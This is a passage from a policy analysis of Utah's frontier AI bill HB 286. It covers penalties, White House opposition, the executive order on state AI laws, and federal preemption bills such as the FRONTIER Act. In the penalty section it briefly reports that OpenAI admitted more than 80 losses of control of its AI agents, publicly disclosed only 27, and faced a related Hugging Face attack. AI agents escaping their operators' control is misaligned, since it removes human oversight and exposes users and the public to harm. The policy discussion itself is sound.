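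The severability clause would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court had struck down one part. This would have worked well for most provisions, but losing the penalty section would have left companies with all their duties under Part 1 and the state with no stated way to enforce them.

Another clause preserved duties and remedies under other laws. A company sued over a child's injury could not have claimed that following its child protection plan automatically shielded it from liability. If the company had broken its plan, the family might have used that as evidence of carelessness, even without a right to sue under HB 286.

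General laws can also apply to conduct that a frontier AI law does not cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a lawsuit that four private groups brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the five companies that HB 286 would very probably have covered. The groups are suing under California's general law on unfair business practices, and HB 286 would have left the equivalent Utah laws in place.

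### Enforcement in the other three states

HB 286's penalty caps were the same as those in New York and Illinois. New York's caps were originally ten times as high, but the March 2026 amendment reduced them, as Morrison Foerster explains.

| | First violation | Each later violation | Five violations | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 286 | $1 million | $3 million | $13 million | Attorney general, on behalf of the Office |
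| California | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million | Attorney general |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million | $13 million | Attorney general |
| New York before the amendment | $10 million | $30 million | $130 million | Attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | $13 million | Attorney general |

New York's law expressly rules out private suits, and the Illinois law doesn't create a right to bring them. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services can itself impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement after a hearing.

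Only California's law was in force in 2026, and by early December Bonta appears not to have sought a penalty under it. His November suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which is probably why he used other laws.

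The older laws offer Bonta remedies that HB 286 did not mention. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The penalties look tiny by comparison. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the figure as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the total would be:

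80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But if a court counted one violation for each of a million customers who read a misleading promise about safety, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Unfortunately, HB 286 did not say how to count violations, which can matter far more than the amount for each one.

### Would the penalties have changed behavior?

TechBuzz News expected this to be a central question as the bill moved forward. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the bill covered, but less than 0.0025% of the revenue of OpenAI, which was above $40 billion a year as of August 2026. A penalty of 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue would have been more than $80 million.

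Breaking the law could easily have been profitable, especially since a company might not have been caught. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $770 million a week. If skipping the outside test let it release its model a week early and raised that week's sales by 1%, it would gain $7.7 million, nearly twice the $4 million maximum penalty for the two violations.

But companies care about more than the fine. A lawsuit brings bad publicity, forces a company to hand over internal documents and can help others suing it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, The Next Web reported. No court had fined it. Reputation doesn't restrain every company equally, though. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article asked, "Do you think xAI would ever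 slow down voluntarily?"

The penalties look weakest against concealment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al.) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. HB 286 had much the same purpose, and to work, such a law needs a penalty that outweighs what a company gains by keeping quiet. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, and the admission now appears in a lawsuit against the company. A Utah company with one very embarrassing incident might have chosen to risk a $1 million penalty rather than report it.

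There is a good argument for keeping some of the penalties low. Binding plans would already have given companies a reason to promise less, and higher penalties would have strengthened that reason. A penalty of $80 million for missing a self-imposed testing deadline would probably have produced plans with no deadlines in them. The argument doesn't apply to penalties for lying or hiding an incident, because a company couldn't avoid those by writing a vaguer plan. HB 286 would have been stronger with a much higher cap for those two violations and the existing caps for the rest.

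## The White House's opposition and the limits on state law

No company faced these penalties, partly because the White House opposed the bill. On 12 February 2026, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state governments, sent a one-sentence memo saying the White House was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo did not identify an objectionable provision, a legal problem or a possible amendment.

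The memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House. Axios' *Scoop*, published on 15 February, reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios that nothing Fiefia could do would have satisfied the official he dealt with. The talks probably began around the start of February, so they could have contributed to the House's hold on 5 February, a week before the memo.

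McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them when a reporter asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz was only slightly clearer, and Cabrera quotes him as understanding the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". HB 286 gave the federal government no instructions, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact published documents to protect national security.

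A better national security argument against the bill was that it would have put confidential reports on stolen weights and unreleased models in a state office with about nine people, which foreign spies might have found easier to break into than a federal agency. Nobody in the administration seems to have made that argument publicly. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive. According to KUER, he told NPR that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater risk than Fiefia's bill.

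### The December 2025 executive order

A memo has no legal force, so Utah could have passed the bill anyway. The administration's plan for dealing with state AI laws came from an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
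- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to some of the money left in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enact such laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
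- Two presidential advisers must draft a proposal asking Congress to preempt conflicting state laws, meaning that federal law would displace them.

The order's child safety exception applies only to the proposal for Congress. Section 8(b) bars the advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety protections, among other subjects. The sections on lawsuits, federal funding and the list of onerous laws have no such exception. Under the order, the Justice Department could have sued Utah over any part of HB 286, including the child protection plan.

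Public descriptions of the exception have often been broader than its text. KUER reported that the order exempted child safety from federal preemption. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* quotes Sacks's promise about child safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that." But the law firm Mintz concludes in its *White House AI Policy Update* that the order does not exempt every state law with a child safety rationale, and that the administration kept its discretion to challenge laws it considers onerous.

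Even in the proposal for Congress, the exception would have protected only part of a law like HB 286. It fits the child protection plan, the child safety summaries, the reports of child safety incidents and the ban on misleading statements about risks to children, but not the public safety plan, the catastrophic risk summaries, the reports of critical safety incidents or the reports on internal use. It fits the employee protections only in part, because an employee could have reported a danger to one child or to a whole city.

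A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment on the memo. If officials objected only to the provisions on catastrophic risk, they could have suggested deleting them, and it is hard to see why anyone would have called the bill unfixable.

### Could the federal government have won in court?

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force would have had to persuade a judge that HB 286 violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

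HB 286 would have had two legal weak points. One of the order's objections is that some state laws reach beyond state borders and burden interstate commerce, and the bill did not limit its duties to models or users in Utah. The order also directs the commerce secretary to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel speech, and compelled speech was the main legal risk for the child safety summaries. A claim that existing federal rules displaced the bill would have been much weaker, because there was no comprehensive federal AI law for the bill to conflict with.

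In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Trump's order had asked the commission to address state laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs. HB 286 would not have required such changes, since a company could have published its plans and summaries without altering its chatbot's outputs.

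A lawsuit can still pressure a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. Utah's leaders had another reason to be cautious, because passing HB 286 might have reopened a dispute that the Senate thought it had settled. In January, Senate leaders told Deseret News that the White House had "backed away" from suing over Utah's existing approach to AI, and Cullimore warned in the same article that HB 286 could conflict with the intent of the order.

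### The case against a state law

The administration mainly argues that 50 sets of rules would make it harder to build AI products. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that developers need certainty and that only Congress can provide it, according to NPR. Sacks has argued that a patchwork of state laws would especially hurt small startups.

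The point about startups hardly applies to HB 286, which reserved its expensive duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The general point has more force. If every state had copied the bill's quarterly reports on internal use, each large developer would have owed 200 a year:

50 × 4 = 200

If the states' rules were identical, a company could write four reports and send each one to 50 offices at little extra cost. Differences between the laws are what make a patchwork expensive. Model Republic argues that Fiefia had kept those differences small by copying California, and that Sacks had praised New York's governor for moving her state's law closer to California's. This is a good answer for the catastrophic risk provisions but a weaker one for the child protection plan, because companies had no equivalent document to adapt.

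According to Cabrera, Republican leaders in Utah also worried that regulating the development of AI might drive companies to countries with looser laws. HB 286 would have applied to developers wherever they were based, so a company could not have avoided it by leaving the country.

A stronger argument is that catastrophic risks are a national problem. The effects of a biological attack would not stop at Utah's border, and federal agencies have classified knowledge of weapons that no state office can match. This argument supports a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. Fiefia told NPR that Congress was in gridlock and "not only will not act, they can't act." Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, agreed that a patchwork was undesirable but wanted states to keep their power to legislate until a strong federal law existed. Her position seems reasonable, and HB 286 was compatible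 with it because the bill let the Office accept equivalent federal reports.

The Abundance Institute objected to regulating AI so early. Its senior fellow Kevin Frazier told Deseret News that AI companies had already shown they could improve their products quickly in response to the market. He also worried that Fiefia's two AI bills might violate the First Amendment by controlling what information people could get from a chatbot, and thought Utah should instead help residents "make informed decisions". The First Amendment concern applies far more to the companion chatbot bill, HB 438, than to HB 286, which banned no content. Markets reward safety only when customers can see it, and a summary of how a chatbot treated children in tests would have helped parents make an informed choice.

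### The replies from Utah and Washington

Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said a week after the memo that "regulation should be left to the states." His explanation, as quoted by KUER, was narrower. He distinguished a company that develops a model to compete with China from one that sells "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." That distinction supports the child protection half of HB 286, although the bill would not have banned the chatbots he described. It gives much less support to the public safety plan, which dealt with how companies test and secure their models.

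Fiefia avoided a fight with the White House. He told Deseret News in January that he shared the goal of American leadership in AI, and after the memo he described the dispute to KUER as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue". But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Sacks of taking a "maximalist approach to banning state AI laws", as quoted in MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. Carson said that lawmakers who had worked for years to protect children online deserved better than a one-line note. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who blame online services for harm to their children, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that the bill was "the bare minimum".

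Supporters could also point to the January poll that found more than 90% support for the bill's requirements. Secure AI Project and Encode, which were promoting the bill, commissioned the poll from Public Opinion Strategies. According to Deseret News, about 80% of Utah voters strongly supported the requirements, 78% wanted lawmakers to prioritize AI safety bills, and 61% opposed Trump's order on state AI laws.

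The last figure is the most useful for judging the dispute with the White House. A clear majority of voters, 61%, opposed the order, but at least 29% (90 minus 61) must have supported the bill's components without opposing the order. Some of them may have had no opinion of the order, while others may have wanted the same rules from Congress. So the poll does not show that nine in ten Utahns wanted their legislature to defy the president.

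### What Tennessee's bill suggests

Tennessee's Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act had much the same purpose as HB 286, and most of its sponsors were Republicans. In April 2026, Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at Secure AI Project, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the latest text incorporated its feedback. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that amendments narrowed the bill considerably, but that it is unclear which came from the White House.

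The table compares the main limits in Tennessee's amended bill with those in HB 286.

| Limit in Tennessee's amended bill | In HB 286? |
|---|---|
| Main duties only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Yes, from $500 million |
| A covered chatbot must have at least a million monthly users | Yes |
| A covered chatbot must bring in $25 million a year | No |
| No duties for certain chatbots, such as those in video games or customer service | No |
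| Catastrophic risk covers only extreme harms | Yes |
| Companies publish summaries, not full internal documents | Yes |
| Exemption for academic research | Yes, at accredited colleges and universities |

HB 286 already had most of these limits when the White House called it unfixable. Fiefia could have added the other two in a few lines, and they would have changed little for ChatGPT or its main competitors. Tennessee's amendments also strengthened the protections for minors and defined them more precisely. If the White House really was willing to tolerate Tennessee's bill, its objection to Utah's is hard to explain from the text of the two bills.

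But this is far from certain, because the account comes from an analyst whose organization was promoting the bill, and officials can comment on a bill without accepting it. The administration may also have softened its position after March, when it published its own recommendations for a federal law.

The Tennessee House passed the bill by 94 votes to 0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The day before, the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The Senate received the House bill on 20 April but took only the first formal step toward considering it, and the bill died there despite whatever the White House had contributed to its text.

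### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The next serious attempt, the Great American AI Act, was narrower. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, and it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026).

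The draft would also have created federal rules. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the draft's transparency and incident reporting duties to those in California and New York. Independent organizations would have audited developers under the supervision of a federal AI center with $100 million a year. The draft also included protections for AI whistleblowers.

The draft's preemption clause covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI but not laws on its use or deployment, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which summarizes Roll Call's report. Fiefia had insisted that his bill, HB 286, "doesn't touch development", while Cullimore feared that it would influence how companies built their models. Under the draft, a court would have had to settle this political dispute. The child protection plan would probably have survived because it concerned a chatbot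 already in use. The public safety plan would have been much more likely to be preempted because it covered testing, security and decisions made before a model's release.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office invited comments on a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act before any formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups raised objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill.

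### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. It has three sponsors from each party. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reports to governments about safety incidents. It would expressly exempt general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and companies that only use or deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for a state's own use of AI.

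The table shows how each federal text would likely affect a law like HB 286. The FRONTIER Act column covers the case where Utah passed its law after Congress acted.

| Provision of HB 286 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Probably void | Void |
| Catastrophic risk summaries before release | Unclear | Void |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Unclear | Void |
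| Reports on risks from internal use | Unclear | Void |
| Child protection plan | Probably spared | Spared |
| Child safety summaries before release | Probably spared | Spared |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Probably spared | Spared |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ban on misleading statements about child safety risk | Probably spared | Spared |
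| Employee protections | Unclear | Probably spared |
| Civil penalties | Only for duties that survived | Only for duties that survived |

The exception for minors would have kept Utah's reporting duty in force, even though the FRONTIER Act's description of incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could easily cover a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt himself. Unlike the exception for rules on deployment, the exception for minors does not require a state to leave developers alone, which matters because HB 286 placed its child safety duties on developers.

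Employees' reports would probably have been safe from preemption for a different reason. The act preempts rules on disclosure and reporting "by a developer", and an engineer who writes to the Office on her own initiative is not the developer.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to classify. It would have prevented a company from lying or leaving out something important, without requiring it to disclose anything. But a company could have argued that a rule against omissions is in effect a duty to disclose. Utah's general consumer protection law would still have applied to false advertising.

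### What Utah would have received in exchange

On catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act is considerably stronger than the provisions it would have displaced. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while HB 286 let each company decide how strict its framework would be. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit like the one Fiefia removed from his bill. The act also counts a model's help with "cyber" weapons as a way catastrophe could occur, so it could cover a gang that uses a model to write malicious software, even if people direct the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, while HB 286 counted only those that involved injury or increased catastrophic risk.

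The penalties are larger too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under the likelier reading of HB 286. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for these penalties, so Utah could have helped enforce the federal law without a law of its own.

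The timing is less satisfactory because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, while the section on state laws has no delay. If that section displaced existing state laws immediately, there could be a year in which California could not enforce its requirement that developers publish a framework and the federal requirement had not yet taken effect.

### What "new" means in section 9(b)

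Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. Whether existing laws would survive depends largely on the word "new."

"New" could mean passed after the federal act. California, New York and Illinois would then keep their laws, and HB 286 would have survived intact if Utah had passed it in 2026. Because Utah did not, it could no longer pass the bill's catastrophic risk provisions.

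"New" could also mean additional to what the federal act requires. On that reading, the date of a state law would not matter. A state could keep a duty that matched the federal one, but not one that went further. HB 286's catastrophic risk provisions would have lost any requirements that went beyond the federal act.

The summary from Trahan's office supports a broad reading of the preemption clause, since it describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws by name. The words "adopt or enforce" also support that reading, because a state can enforce a law it passed years ago. But "enforce" might refer only to laws that states pass in defiance of the act, and judges generally give more weight to a law's text than to a sponsor's summary. If Congress means to displace the three existing laws, it should list them in the act.

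Trahan has since moved toward protecting state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, and a rewrite along these lines is under way. Most of HB 286's public safety provisions would probably fall below such a floor because they required no audit and set no minimum standard.

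A harder case would arise if a state gave companies five days to report stolen weights but capped the penalty at $1 million, while the federal law allowed longer and fined companies daily. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and that choice could determine which law a company has to obey. Fiefia was still debating preemption in December, with an industry representative and a privacy advocate at a Washington conference (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
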